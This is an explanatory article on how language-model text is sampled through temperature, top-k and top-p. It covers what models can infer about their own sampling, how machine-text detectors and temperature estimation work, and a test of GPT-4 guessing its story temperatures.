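# What Language Models Know About How Their Own Text Is Sampled

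## How a language model's text is sampled and what the model could know about it

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text as input and computes a probability for each token, a word or part of a word, that could come next. Chat programs such as ChatGPT and Claude write one token at a time. A separate routine picks the next token at random according to the network's probabilities, then the software adds it to the text and runs the network again. Engineers call this random choice sampling, and they call the whole procedure that turns probabilities into chosen tokens decoding. The best-known decoding setting is temperature, a number that controls how often the routine picks a token other than the most likely one.

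Most chatbots can explain temperature quite well, but they may know little or nothing about how their own text is being sampled in the current conversation, because the network and the sampling routine are separate pieces of software and very little information passes between them. Researchers have tested this by asking models to guess their temperature or identify their own writing, and by measuring what changes inside a model when it reads text it produced. How to interpret the results depends on how sampling works.

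### From a text to one more token

Suppose the text so far is "The soup was too". The software splits it into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. The network then passes these lists through a stack of layers. In every layer, a step called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each later one, and a second step transforms each token's numbers separately. A token's numbers at any point in the stack are called its hidden state. From the last hidden state at "too", the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually contains tens of thousands of tokens or more. The whole computation from tokens to logits is called a forward pass.

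Logits can be negative and don't add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Temperature, written T, enters at this point. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, a guide for business researchers who label documents with language models, give the usual formula:

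p_T(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. At T = 1, the formula gives the model's original probabilities. For any other T, dividing the logits by T is equivalent to raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

Suppose the model gives "hot" a probability of 0.70, "salty" 0.20, "thin" 0.10 and every other word zero. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so the routine squares the probabilities to get 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, then divides them by their sum, 0.54, to get the first column below. At T = 2 the power is one half, so the routine takes square roots and divides those by their sum.

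| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| salty | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| thin | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Temperature changes the odds but not the ranking. "Hot" is 7 times as likely as "thin" at T = 1, 49 times as likely at T = 0.5 and about 2.6 times as likely at T = 2.

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero. According to *Temperature*, a page in the French AI company Mistral's documentation, the convention is to take the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding. In Mistral's example, a small model is asked to name the best mythical creature in one word. It always answers "Dragon" at T = 0, but at T = 0.2 the sampler can also draw the token "Un", presumably the start of "Unicorn".

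Many systems also remove the least likely tokens before they draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The routine then rescales the remaining probabilities. If it applies top-p after temperature, the temperature affects how many tokens top-p keeps. With p = 0.85 in the soup example, top-p keeps only "hot" at T = 0.5, "hot" and "salty" at T = 1, and all three words at T = 2.

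In the last step, the routine draws a token. In effect, it lays the surviving tokens end to end along a line from 0 to 1, each taking up a length equal to its probability, then generates a random number in that range and picks the token it lands on. The source of the random number can also be changed. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes replacing an arbitrary random number generator with one that depends on a secret key and the previous few words. Someone with the key can later check whether a text fits the pattern, but a reader without it notices nothing.

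None of these settings matters much when only one next word is at all likely. In Anthropic's example, the word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" has to be "Mathematica", so neither the watermark nor temperature, at ordinary values, can affect the choice.

### What reaches the next forward pass

The forward pass does not use the temperature, T. The network takes in tokens and outputs logits, which separate code then divides by T. Changing T at one step, say from 0.5 to 2, therefore changes none of the numbers the network computes for that step. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) walks through the code of nanoGPT, a small open-source program for training and running language models. The program calls the network to get the logits, divides them by the temperature, optionally discards all but the top k, applies softmax,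 draws a token and adds it to the sequence.

Suppose someone opens a new conversation and asks a model for its temperature, and the model immediately answers with a single-token number. The logits behind that answer are the same at every temperature. A higher temperature spreads the answers more widely over repeated trials, but it can't make the logits favor a higher number.

Each draw affects the text that follows. The software can't sample a token until it has chosen the previous one, which *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) identifies as a limit on speed. But only the chosen token carries over to the next step. *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure as computing a whole distribution, sampling from it once and then discarding it. At the next step, the software looks up the chosen token's embedding in a table,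 an operation that *N-GRPO* (2026) writes out in symbols. The table has one entry per token, so the entry for "hot" is the same whether "hot" had a 91 percent or a 52 percent chance of being sampled.

The mathematics doesn't require engineers to feed only the chosen token into the next step. Zhuang and colleagues propose Mixture of Inputs, which feeds in a blend of the chosen token and the distribution it came from. They report better results in mathematics, coding and graduate-level question answering on several open models, with no extra training. A model run this way would get direct information about how close in probability the chosen token and its alternatives had been, which standard decoding doesn't provide.

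The same separation also means that the model's next forward pass doesn't depend on whether a token was sampled or typed by a person. Suppose the text is "The soup was too hot". The model may have received the first four words and the routine drawn "hot", or a person may have typed all five. The next forward pass gets the same tokens either way, so it computes the same hidden states and logits. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) formally defines generation this way, with the sampled token added to the sequence and the longer sequence used as the new input.

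Sampling leaves no memory separate from what the model would compute by reading the same text. Attention uses two vectors for each earlier token in each layer, a key and a value, which the software stores in the KV cache to avoid computing them again. In these models, a token's hidden states depend only on that token and the ones before it, so computing the keys and values one token at a time while writing gives the same numbers as computing them all at once while reading, up to rounding. The rounding can differ because the order of the additions can differ between the two cases, but it is hard to see how a model could use differences in the last decimal places.

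This equality holds for the same tokens in the same place, and in practice people change one or the other without noticing. Copying an answer from the model's turn into the user's turn changes the markers around it. Retyping a text can change how the software splits it into tokens. Anthropic's *Release notes* for Claude Fable 5, one of its 2026 models, state that users never receive the raw chain of thought, so pasting back only the visible answer gives the model less context than it had in the original run.

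### Whose text the model has learned from

Developers make a chat model in two stages. They first train a network to predict the next token across a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. They then train the base model further on example conversations, judgments about which of two answers is better, or rewards for correct solutions. The result is a post-trained model, which answers as an assistant.

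Base and post-trained models differ in what their training could have taught them about their own output. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) point out that a base model is trained only to predict a fixed body of text. It never receives its own output as input during training, so training doesn't reward it for recognising that output. They suggest that post-training might change this. If developers select for good answers, a model could benefit from recognising that it is continuing its own work, and from concentrating its probabilities so that random sampling is less likely to spoil the answer. This is a hypothesis about incentives, and it doesn't require the model to have access to the temperature setting.

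Researchers call text on-policy if the same model produced it in the same setting, and off-policy otherwise. A prefill mixes the two, because someone writes the beginning of the model's turn and the model continues from there. For example, if someone prefills "The soup was too salty" and the model would probably have written "hot" instead of "salty", it still continues from "salty".

A prefilled token looks the same to the model as a sampled one, with no label to distinguish it. The only clue is how well it fits, since the model had assigned "salty" a lower probability than "hot". If a prefill matched, token for token, what the model would have sampled, neither the model nor anyone else could detect it. Outside researchers can no longer test prefills on every commercial system, because Anthropic doesn't accept them for Claude Fable 5 and some other recent models. They can still use older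 models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

### Four places the knowledge could come from

If the temperature is never an input to the network, any true statement a model makes about its own sampling must be based on something else, and there are four possibilities.

One source of knowledge is the documents about language models in the training data. Mistral's page, a typical example, explains the softmax formula and recommends very low temperatures for mathematics and classification and higher ones for brainstorming or fiction. A model that has learned from many such pages can give a good account of temperature and may guess sensibly at common values. But the pages describe language models in general, or a product as it stood on the day of writing. In 2025, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes*, the company lowered the default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all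 its models at once. Because this changed the decoding and not the networks, no model already in service could have learned of it from its training. Similarly, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, announced the watermark in August, and in November listed Opus 4.7 among the models whose text carries it. Opus 4.7 may well have learned about watermarking from its training data, but it can't have learned about its own watermark that way.

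A developer can also write the temperature into the prompt, and the model can then repeat it. Some companies already provide other settings this way. With the task budgets that Anthropic introduced in April 2026, the user gives the model an advisory limit on the tokens for a long job, and the model receives a running countdown as it works. A model that correctly reports its remaining budget is repeating a number from its input, which anyone with the same transcript could do, and it cannot check that number against the sampler.

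The text already in the context, including the model's own earlier output, also provides evidence about the temperature. The word "thin" appears about ten times as often at T = 2 as at T = 0.5, and with a long enough passage, one can estimate the temperature from how many unlikely choices it contains. An outside reader has the same passage but may not know the probabilities the model started from well enough to tell which choices were unlikely.

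The fourth candidate is the internal states that the KV cache carries forward. When the model predicted the word after "too", it computed many intermediate results, and later steps can reach some of these through attention. A network could in principle compare what it had been about to predict with the token that then appeared. Asvin G. and Lindsey report evidence that models do represent something like this internally. However, the cache holds only keys and values from inside the layers, not the final logits or the probabilities after temperature.

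The network computes all of these internal states from the tokens, so, given the network's weights, they reveal nothing about the temperature that isn't already in the text. They can give the model its own earlier predictions, which help it judge which words were surprising, but they aren't independent evidence of the temperature. An observer with the weights could recompute those predictions by running the text through the network, while an observer with only the text would have to approximate them. Much of the argument over whether models introspect is about that difference.

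Researchers can often tell the possible sources of a model's answer apart by experiment. If they change only the temperature and keep the model and prompt fixed, the training documents and the prompt are the same in every run. If the answer tracks the temperature, the information must have come through the text, possibly with help from the model's internal states. If the answer doesn't change, the model is most likely repeating something it learned about similar models.

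### Models with no temperature control

What a model learned about temperature may be out of date. Older documents treat it as a setting the user chooses, but users can't choose it for many current models. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) tested how far 205 models can count repeated letters, and they requested temperature 0 for every model. The request had no effect on 33 of them, about one in six. Of these, 27 were OpenAI models in the o-series and GPT-5 families, which reject the setting. Five were Anthropic models from Opus 4.7 onward, some of which reject the setting while others accept but ignore it. The last was a Google model that also accepts but ignores it.

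Other research teams have faced the same restriction. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) requested temperature 0 throughout but had to run GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 at their providers' defaults. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), which covers newer systems including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, set no temperature for any model that reasons before it answers, because several providers reject an explicit value. It gives the default as roughly 1.0.

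The figure of 33 comes from one catalogue and one definition, and would change slightly with others. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, rejects a temperature of 0, according to *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), though this alone doesn't show that it rejects other values. Dai and Fan list GPT-5.2 as rejecting temperature, but a table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, lists it as accepting temperature and top-p when the user turns reasoning off. The two sources could both be right if they used the model in different modes.

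Text is still sampled when users can't change the temperature. In *GPT-5 models*, another thread on that forum, a developer quotes an error message saying that GPT-5 mini supports only the default temperature of 1. The routine still divides by that temperature and draws at random. If a GPT-5 model's answer suggests lowering its temperature for more predictable output, the user can't follow that advice, although it was sound for earlier models.

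Ignoring the setting without returning an error is worse, because it can also lead a developer to put false information in the prompt. Dai and Fan list Claude Opus 5 among the models that do this. A developer who requests temperature 0 from it gets no error and may then write "your temperature is 0" in the instructions, not knowing that this is false.

Even a service that accepts temperature 0 may not behave like textbook greedy decoding. Dai and Fan ran their counting test five times at temperature 0 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. For 83 percent of the sequence lengths that all five runs had in common, the runs were either all right or all wrong. Independent random draws with the same average accuracy would have agreed on 87 percent, so the runs were no more consistent than chance would predict. Dai and Fan don't identify the cause. Rounding is one plausible contributor, since a tiny numerical difference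 can flip the choice between two nearly equal logits, and every later token then follows from a different text.

They also checked a reseller that offered access to models under Claude, GPT and Grok names. They asked the same question eight times at temperature 0 on the Claude route and got two different answers. The operator later confirmed that a single Anthropic model was used for all the Claude names. To test a model's beliefs about its temperature, a researcher first has to establish what the temperature was, most reliably by running the sampler on their own machine.

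## What sampling leaves behind in a text

A model has to infer its temperature from the text, so the text limits how accurately it can do so. The limit is how well a perfect reader could do if it knew the probability the model gave to every token at T = 1 and could do any calculation with those numbers. If even this reader can't tell whether a passage was sampled at T = 0.5 or T = 1, a model that names the right temperature has either guessed or relied on something else, such as documentation or the prompt.

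### Surprise compared with entropy

The surprise of a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. In the soup example, "hot" has a surprise of 0.36 nats, "salty" 1.61 and "thin" 2.30. The entropy is the average of these three surprises, weighted by the model's probabilities, and comes to 0.80 nats. Entropy is near zero when one token is almost certain and grows as the prediction spreads out.

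If the routine draws at another temperature while the reader keeps using the T = 1 probabilities, the average surprise changes. At T = 0.5 the routine draws "hot" 91 percent of the time, and the average surprise is about 0.49 nats. At T = 1 it is 0.80, the same as the entropy. At T = 2 the unlikely words turn up more often, and the average is 1.09. The same pattern holds at every position where the possible tokens differ in probability. A reader can therefore add up surprise minus entropy over a passage. The temperature was probably above 1 if the total is positive and below 1 if it is negative.

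Surprise alone wouldn't be enough, because it depends on the subject as well as the temperature. The word after "Principia" has almost no surprise at any ordinary temperature, while the first word of a poem may have a lot even at a low one. Subtracting the entropy of the model's predictions corrects for this. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) proves that in a long text sampled from a model at T = 1, the average surprise is very likely to be close to the average entropy.

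Some programs for detecting machine-written text already use this comparison. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) starts from the idea that machines favor probable words more than people do. Its score, as *Glimpse* (2024) writes it, is

d = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

Here log p(x) is the log probability of the text, μ is the expected value of log p(x) if the model had drawn each token itself, and σ is the expected spread. The numerator is entropy minus surprise, so a high score means the text is less surprising than expected. Dividing by σ raised the detector's average AUC by only 0.002. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

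If this reasoning is right, such detectors should work for text sampled below T = 1 and fail above it. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, tested this with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. They had the model answer prompts matched to 2,000 human texts, each under 37 decoding settings, then ran Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, a similar detector that divides the surprise by an expected surprise instead of subtracting. The second column gives perplexity, which is e raised to the average surprise.

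| Temperature | Perplexity | AUC, Binoculars | AUC, Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 1.1 | 612 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| 1.2 | 7,049 | 0.006 | 0.26 |
| 1.3 | 14,476 | 0.002 | 0.17 |

An AUC near 0 means that Binoculars scored nearly every machine text as more human than the human ones. The scores still separate the two groups, so someone who knew that the temperature was above 1 could reverse them and detect the machine texts almost perfectly.

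At T = 1 the perplexity was 38, so a rise of 0.1 in temperature multiplied it by 16. In the soup example the same rise adds only about 0.05 nats of surprise, which would multiply perplexity by 1.05. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of nearly impossible tokens, and their combined probability becomes noticeable as the temperature rises. Once the routine draws one, the model has to continue from it, which also changes how spread out its later predictions are. Dubois and colleagues describe the texts with the most varied vocabulary as nonsensical, with grammatical errors and even changes of language. The averages are also sensitive to a few very strange texts. For another decoding method, the perplexity was 307 at one setting and below 20 at the settings on either side.

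### How precisely a reader can estimate the temperature

The sign of surprise minus entropy gives only a direction. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, derives the best estimate of the value itself by the standard method of maximum likelihood. For each candidate temperature, one calculates how probable this exact text would have been, then picks the temperature that makes it most probable. The answer is the T that satisfies

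Σ z_i(observed) = Σ E[z_i | T]

The left side adds up the logits of the tokens that appeared, and the right side adds up the average logits expected from draws at temperature T. Suppose a reader sees 100 independent completions of the soup sentence. If 70 are "hot", 20 "salty" and 10 "thin", the estimate of T is exactly 1. If the counts are 52, 28 and 20, it is about 2.

The same equation gives the likely error, a step that Mikhaylovskiy's paper doesn't take. Let V be the variance of the logits when the routine draws tokens at temperature T. Over n tokens, chance moves the observed sum by about √(nV). A small change δ in the temperature moves the expected sum by about nVδ/T². Chance can therefore imitate a temperature change of the size at which these two are equal, which gives the standard error:

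standard error of T ≈ T² / √(nV)

In real text, V varies by position, so the sum of the variances replaces nV. The formula is a local approximation that treats the expected sum as a straight line near the true temperature, which works well for long texts but badly for short ones. The following figures come from applying the formula to the soup example, not from an experiment.

| Temperature | Variance of logits | Standard error, 100 tokens |
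|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

With 100 choices as open as the one after "too", a perfect reader could tell T = 0.5 from T = 1 with confidence but would often confuse 0.9 with 1.1. Halving the error takes four times as many tokens. High temperatures are harder to estimate than low ones, because the probabilities change less and less as T rises.

Most choices in ordinary prose are less open than this. Suppose that at each position one token has a probability of 0.997 and one rival has 0.003. The variance is then about 0.10, and 20 tokens at T = 1 give a standard error of about 0.7, which covers most of the settings people use. The formula is crude for a text this short, but the exact probabilities give the same result. The chance of getting the expected token all 20 times is 94 percent at T = 1, nearly 100 percent at T = 0.5 and 34 percent at T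 = 2. If a confident model writes a short sentence of 20 expected tokens, the reader therefore has almost no evidence for choosing between T = 0.5 and T = 1, and only weak evidence against T = 2.

Very low temperatures cause a similar problem even in long texts. The soup routine has an 82 percent chance of drawing "hot" 100 times in a row at T = 0.2, and is almost certain to do so at T = 0.1. If this happens at both temperatures, the two texts are identical, and the best estimate of the temperature is zero for both.

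Mikhaylovskiy tested how well a text's sampling temperature can be estimated. He had models from six families, among them Qwen, Llama and Gemma, each write ten texts of 200 tokens at 25 temperatures from 0.001 to 2.401, with no top-k or top-p. In the middle of the range, most estimates based on a model's own probabilities were close to the true temperature. At low temperatures the estimates were wrong because different settings had produced the same text. They also deviated systematically at high temperatures, which Mikhaylovskiy cannot yet explain. The formula predicts larger random errors there, but random error is unlikely to be the whole cause of a systematic deviation.

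### Who can make the estimate

Anyone with the model's probabilities can make this calculation, including someone who runs a copy of the model. A correct estimate by the model would therefore show that it can use the evidence in the text, but not that it has evidence an outsider lacks.

A more basic difficulty is that lowering the temperature can have the same effect on a text as using a more confident model. If a more confident model gives "hot" 0.91, "salty" 0.07 and "thin" 0.02 at T = 1, its output has exactly the same statistics as the original model's output at T = 0.5. A reader with only the text can't tell the two cases apart, however long the text is, without knowing which model wrote it.

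Post-training can make a model's text look as if it had been sampled at a lower temperature. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, a blog post about experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3, describes what happened when an older version of the model and a version trained on human feedback were each asked to pick a random number. At the same temperature, the older version gave varied answers, while the newer one almost always answered 63 to that wording. A reader who assumed that the older version had written the newer one's answers would conclude that someone had lowered the temperature.

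In Mikhaylovskiy's experiments, Qwen, Llama and Granite models estimated the sampling temperature of each other's text reasonably well, and did best within their own family. Models that DeepSeek had trained to reason step by step usually gave estimates that were too high. Mikhaylovskiy attributes this to their narrower probability distributions, which assign low probability to another model's ordinary choices. When a Gemma or Phi model either generated the text or estimated its temperature, the estimate often had little or no relation to the true value. The best estimator overall was the base model Qwen3-14B-Base. Someone without the original model's weights can therefore sometimes get a good estimate from a related model, but can't tell from the text alone whether the estimate is good.

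The method also gives a temperature for text that was not sampled from a model. Mikhaylovskiy used Qwen3-14B-Base to estimate temperatures for 300 texts from each of nine collections. Python code had the lowest estimate, at 0.92, and jokes and news items had the highest, at 1.10. Values near 1 are expected because training adjusts a model's probabilities to match the text people write. An estimate of 1 is therefore consistent with both human and machine writing.

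Someone who can query the system can learn more about its sampling than the model knows, because they can send the same prompt a thousand times and count the answers, whereas a single conversation contains only one draw at each position. *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023) uses this method to tell top-k from top-p and to estimate k and p, with prompts designed to make many next words about equally likely. If an interface also returns probabilities, the temperature can be calculated from them. For example, if "hot" is 7 times as likely as "thin" before temperature is applied and 49 times as likely after, T must be 0.5, since 49 is 7 squared. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) recovered temperatures from probabilities to within about 0.01, for example 0.757 for a true value of 0.75.

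Readers can learn something about how a text was sampled without seeing any probabilities. At T = 1.3, the text from Llama-3.2-3B is so garbled that anyone can see something is wrong. Classifiers can learn subtler differences from labeled examples. For *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models* (2020), Tay, Bahri and colleagues generated tens of thousands of news articles at each of several settings with Grover, an early news-writing model, and trained classifiers to identify the setting from the article. With top-p values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, the classifiers were right about 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. With more widely spaced values of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75, they were right about 70 percent of the time. A classifier that ignored word order did almost as well as one that used it, so the evidence is mostly in which words appear.

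This is consistent with the point about temperature and confidence. The classifiers were trained on thousands of articles by the same model, each labeled with its sampling setting, so they learned what the model's output looks like at each setting. Tay and colleagues also varied top-k and top-p rather than temperature. A model trained on many labeled samples of its own output could perhaps identify the setting too, but base models get no such samples in training.

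### Words that the sampler cannot choose

Top-k and top-p make some tokens impossible instead of merely rare, so they leave a different kind of evidence. Top-p at 0.85 and T = 1 removes the word "thin", so a single "thin" would prove to a perfect reader that the soup routine wasn't using those settings. The absence of "thin" is weaker evidence and builds up over many draws. Without top-p, the chance of seeing no "thin" is 12 percent in 20 draws and about half a percent in 50.

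People often choose words that a sampler would have cut. In *The Truncation Blind Spot* (March 2026), Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues ran human-written fiction, encyclopedia articles and news through five open models and checked where each word ranked among the model's predictions. The typical human choice ranked first or second, but the average rank was between 50 and 155 because a few choices ranked very low. Top-k sampling with k = 10 could not have produced 18 percent of the human tokens. With k = 50, or with top-p at 0.9, the figure was about 8 percent.

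Samplers mostly cut words that carry meaning, such as nouns and verbs. One test used three sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and allowed only the ten most likely tokens at each step (k = 10). This limit excluded 42 percent of the tokens in content words, compared with 12 percent in words such as "the" and "of".

The share of human tokens that a setting excluded was close to the share of probability it removed. For example, top-p at 0.9 removed about 8 percent of the probability on average and excluded 8.8 percent of the human tokens in one analysis. Across a whole collection, people's choices are therefore distributed roughly as if someone had sampled them from the model at T = 1, which agrees with Mikhaylovskiy's estimates. The model may still predict individual writers poorly, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

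Garcés Arias and colleagues then tested how easily simple classifiers could tell human text from machine text generated with different decoding methods. They compared 5,261 human texts with 1.86 million texts generated by six open models under 59 settings. For each combination of model, subject area and setting, they trained classifiers on two features. One was predictability, the average log probability of the text according to a separate model, OPT-2.7B. The other was lexical diversity, which falls when a text repeats sequences of two, three or four words.

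| Decoding method | Range of settings | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 3 to 50 candidate texts | 0.997 |
| Contrastive search | 1 to 50 candidate tokens, five penalty strengths | 0.981 |
| Temperature | 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.957 |
| Top-p | 0.6 to 0.95 | 0.956 |
| Top-k | 1 to 50 | 0.948 |

Beam search keeps several candidate texts at once and extends the ones with the highest total probability. Contrastive search picks from the top k tokens but penalizes choices that make the text repetitive. The scores in the table are for a random forest classifier, and two simpler types of classifier gave similar results.

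Looser settings generally made the text harder to detect. For top-p, the AUC fell from 0.978 at p = 0.6 to 0.935 at p = 0.95. For top-k, it fell from 0.988 at k = 1 to 0.924 at k = 15, before rising to 0.955 at k = 50. Some of the lowest scores in the study came from sampling at T = 1. One classifier scored 0.53, barely better than guessing, on news text that Falcon 2 wrote at that temperature.

Cutting unlikely tokens is probably not the only cause of these differences. Garcés Arias and colleagues also tried samplers that drop only tokens below a minimum probability, which excludes fewer of the tokens humans choose. Compared with top-p at 0.9, the loosest of these samplers lowered the AUC by 0.14 for Qwen2-7B but raised it slightly for GPT2-XL. The main experiment also used the software library's default settings, which can cut more tokens than the named sampler does, so the temperature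 row may not show the effect of temperature alone.

The classifiers didn't need the model that wrote the text. OPT-2.7B supplied the probabilities for all of them, and a classifier trained only on text from GPT2-XL had an average AUC of 0.949 on five newer models, practically the same as classifiers trained on each of those models. A model that noticed these features would learn that a text came from some machine with some restrictive sampler, whether the text was its own or another model's.

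The classifiers also only had to separate machine text from human text, which is easier than identifying the sampling setting. Even then, a detector's accuracy can depend heavily on the settings it has seen. Dubois and colleagues trained a detector on human text and text sampled above T = 1, and it was right 52 percent of the time when tested on text sampled below T = 1. Training on a mixture of all the settings raised accuracy to at least 95 percent for each setting. When the researchers replaced the human texts with news articles from another source, accuracy fell to 72 percent on average.

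### Base models that remark on machine-written text

Some people who experiment with base models report that a model will interrupt a text with a remark that a machine wrote it. One might expect this behavior if base models can detect the traces of sampling without being prompted.

The best-known reports come from an AI researcher who writes under the name Janus. According to Astral Codex Ten, GPT-3 sometimes repeated one sentence many times, then wrote that this was an example of text produced by a transformer language model. A transformer is the kind of network that most language models use. In one case, the model was writing documentation for Loom, Janus's tool for exploring alternative continuations of a text. It produced the word "and" on line after line, then wrote that the essay discusses how to use GPT-2.

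An early tester of GPT-4's base version reported that after a passage that wasn't fully coherent, the model would often produce a complaint about the gibberish and then the token that ends a text. The tester said this had happened several times and that earlier base models had been more tolerant of flaws. Other outputs contained warnings that the user was handling a dangerous technology that understood itself.

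These reports are anecdotes. Nobody counted how many texts the models had written without such a remark, and the accounts don't give the temperature. The tester of GPT-4's base version was still waiting for OpenAI's permission to publish the outputs. Selection is another problem, because users of Loom generate several continuations, keep the one they like best and repeat. One striking example is a Harry Potter story whose characters seem to realize that they exist only on the page, and Astral Codex Ten calls it a "rigged demo" for this reason. The documentation for Loom was also already about an AI writing tool, so a sentence about GPT-2 isn't far from its subject.

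Still, the reports are plausible, and people who work with base models have proposed two explanations. One is that checking a text is often easier than producing it. Suppose a base model has to continue "The prime factors of 8,633 are". The answer is 89 and 97, which is hard to find in one attempt, so the model may write 89 and 93. Rejecting that answer is easy, because 9 times 3 ends in 7 and 8,633 ends in 3. A model that couldn't avoid the mistake could therefore recognize it a few tokens later, and would then have to continue a text it now predicts to be wrong.

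This explains how a model could detect a flaw, but not why it would attribute the flaw to a machine. People make arithmetic mistakes too, and a base model trained on their writing should mostly continue with a correction or more mistakes. The explanation also doesn't require the model to identify the flaw as its own, since the same mistake typed by a person would have the same effect.

The other explanation fills this gap with the training data. GPT-3 learned from internet text that included discussions of GPT-2, and many of the passages with endless loops were GPT-2 samples that someone then commented on. A remark about language models is then a likely continuation of a loop, and can be even if machine text is rare. Suppose that 1 document in 10,000 contains a machine sample and that loops are 5,000 times as common in those documents as in others. By Bayes' rule, about a third of the documents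 with a loop contain a machine sample. These numbers are invented, but they show that a strange enough passage can outweigh a low starting probability.

Astral Codex Ten gives a similar account of GPT-3's stories. If a character in a Victorian novel takes out a cell phone, the model has to predict what kind of human-written text would contain such a scene, and a dream or a simulation is a reasonable guess. The characters then start to discuss whether their world is real. The mistake prompts the model to generate an explanation, but the training data determine which one.

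The wording of the remarks supports the training-data explanation. GPT-3 wrote about GPT-2, which people had discussed online before GPT-3 was trained, rather than about itself. If it had recognized its own output, it would have had no reason to name an older model, although it may have had no better name to use. If the explanation is right, later base models should make such remarks more readily, since their training data contain more machine text and more discussion of it. The report about GPT-4's base version fits this, but that model was also more capable than GPT-3 and so better at spotting errors.

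Machine text in the training data could also teach a base model to estimate temperature. If some of that text was sampled from a similar model at T = 0.7, its next words are more predictable than usual, and a model that inferred the temperature from the earlier words would predict them better. Training would then reward a rough version of Mikhaylovskiy's estimate. No one has shown that base models learn this, and they do badly when researchers ask them directly which texts they wrote.

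An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would give a base model passages on subjects unrelated to AI, some it had sampled itself at known temperatures, some sampled by another model, and some written by people, with similar errors added. They would then count the remarks about machines in every continuation. If the rate depended only on how flawed a passage was, noticing errors would be enough to explain it. If loops led to more remarks than equally obvious human mistakes did, that would point to the training data. Only a higher rate for the model's own samples than for equally flawed text by a similar model would suggest that it recognized its own writing.

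## GPT-4, Gemini and others guess their own temperature

The most direct way to test whether a model can infer its own temperature is to set the temperature, have the model write something and ask it to guess. A forum commenter called Lovre did this with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and found that its guesses rose with the true temperature. Two later groups of researchers asked models for a single sentence instead of a story. One group published examples of correct answers, while the other found that the answers were no better than chance. The groups also disagree about whether a correct answer would count as introspection.

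### Two hundred stories by GPT-4

For each story, Lovre picked a temperature at random between 0.5 and 1.5, had GPT-4 write at that temperature, and then asked it to guess the temperature. Lovre sampled every guess at T = 1, so a high story temperature could garble the story but not the guess.

Over 200 stories, the correlation between GPT-4's guesses and the true temperatures was about 0.62, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Luck is a very unlikely explanation, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.70. The guesses were still rough. Always answering 1.0 would have given a typical error of 0.29, and GPT-4's guesses, even after the best linear correction, would have reduced that only to about 0.23.

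Lovre also compared GPT-4's guesses for pairs of stories. GPT-4 guessed higher for the story with the higher temperature 73 percent of the time, counting ties as half right because it often guessed round numbers. For stories whose temperatures were more than 0.3 apart, the figure was 83 percent. About half of all pairs are that far apart when the temperatures are spread evenly, so GPT-4 must have ordered the closer pairs correctly only about 63 percent of the time.

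OpenAI allowed temperatures from 0 to 2, but Lovre left out both ends of the range. Below 0.5, the stories were so similar to the one at T = 0 that GPT-4's guesses hardly changed. Above 1.5, the stories were often incoherent. One written at T = 1.6 begins "Once upon a time, in Eruanna; a charming grand country circled by glistening rivers". Its grammar starts to fail by the second sentence, and it soon becomes a mix of unrelated words, scraps of code and characters from other alphabets, which makes the high temperature obvious.

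Some of the stories that Lovre kept were probably broken too, since text that often becomes incoherent above 1.5 is likely to do so sometimes at 1.4. A few such easy cases can produce a high correlation. Suppose every story above 1.3 was visibly broken, and GPT-4 gave one guess for broken stories and another for the rest. The correlation would be 0.69, higher than the one Lovre found, even though the guesses would not distinguish between readable stories at different temperatures. But this crude method would order only 66 percent of the pairs correctly. GPT-4 ordered 73 percent correctly, so it probably made some finer distinctions too.

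Lovre planned to test how well people did on the same stories but never did, and didn't compare GPT-4 with any other reader. The result therefore shows that the stories contained evidence about the temperature and that GPT-4 could use some of it, but not that having written them gave GPT-4 any advantage. GPT-4 could also have used cues other than word choice, such as length, if stories at high temperatures tended to be longer.

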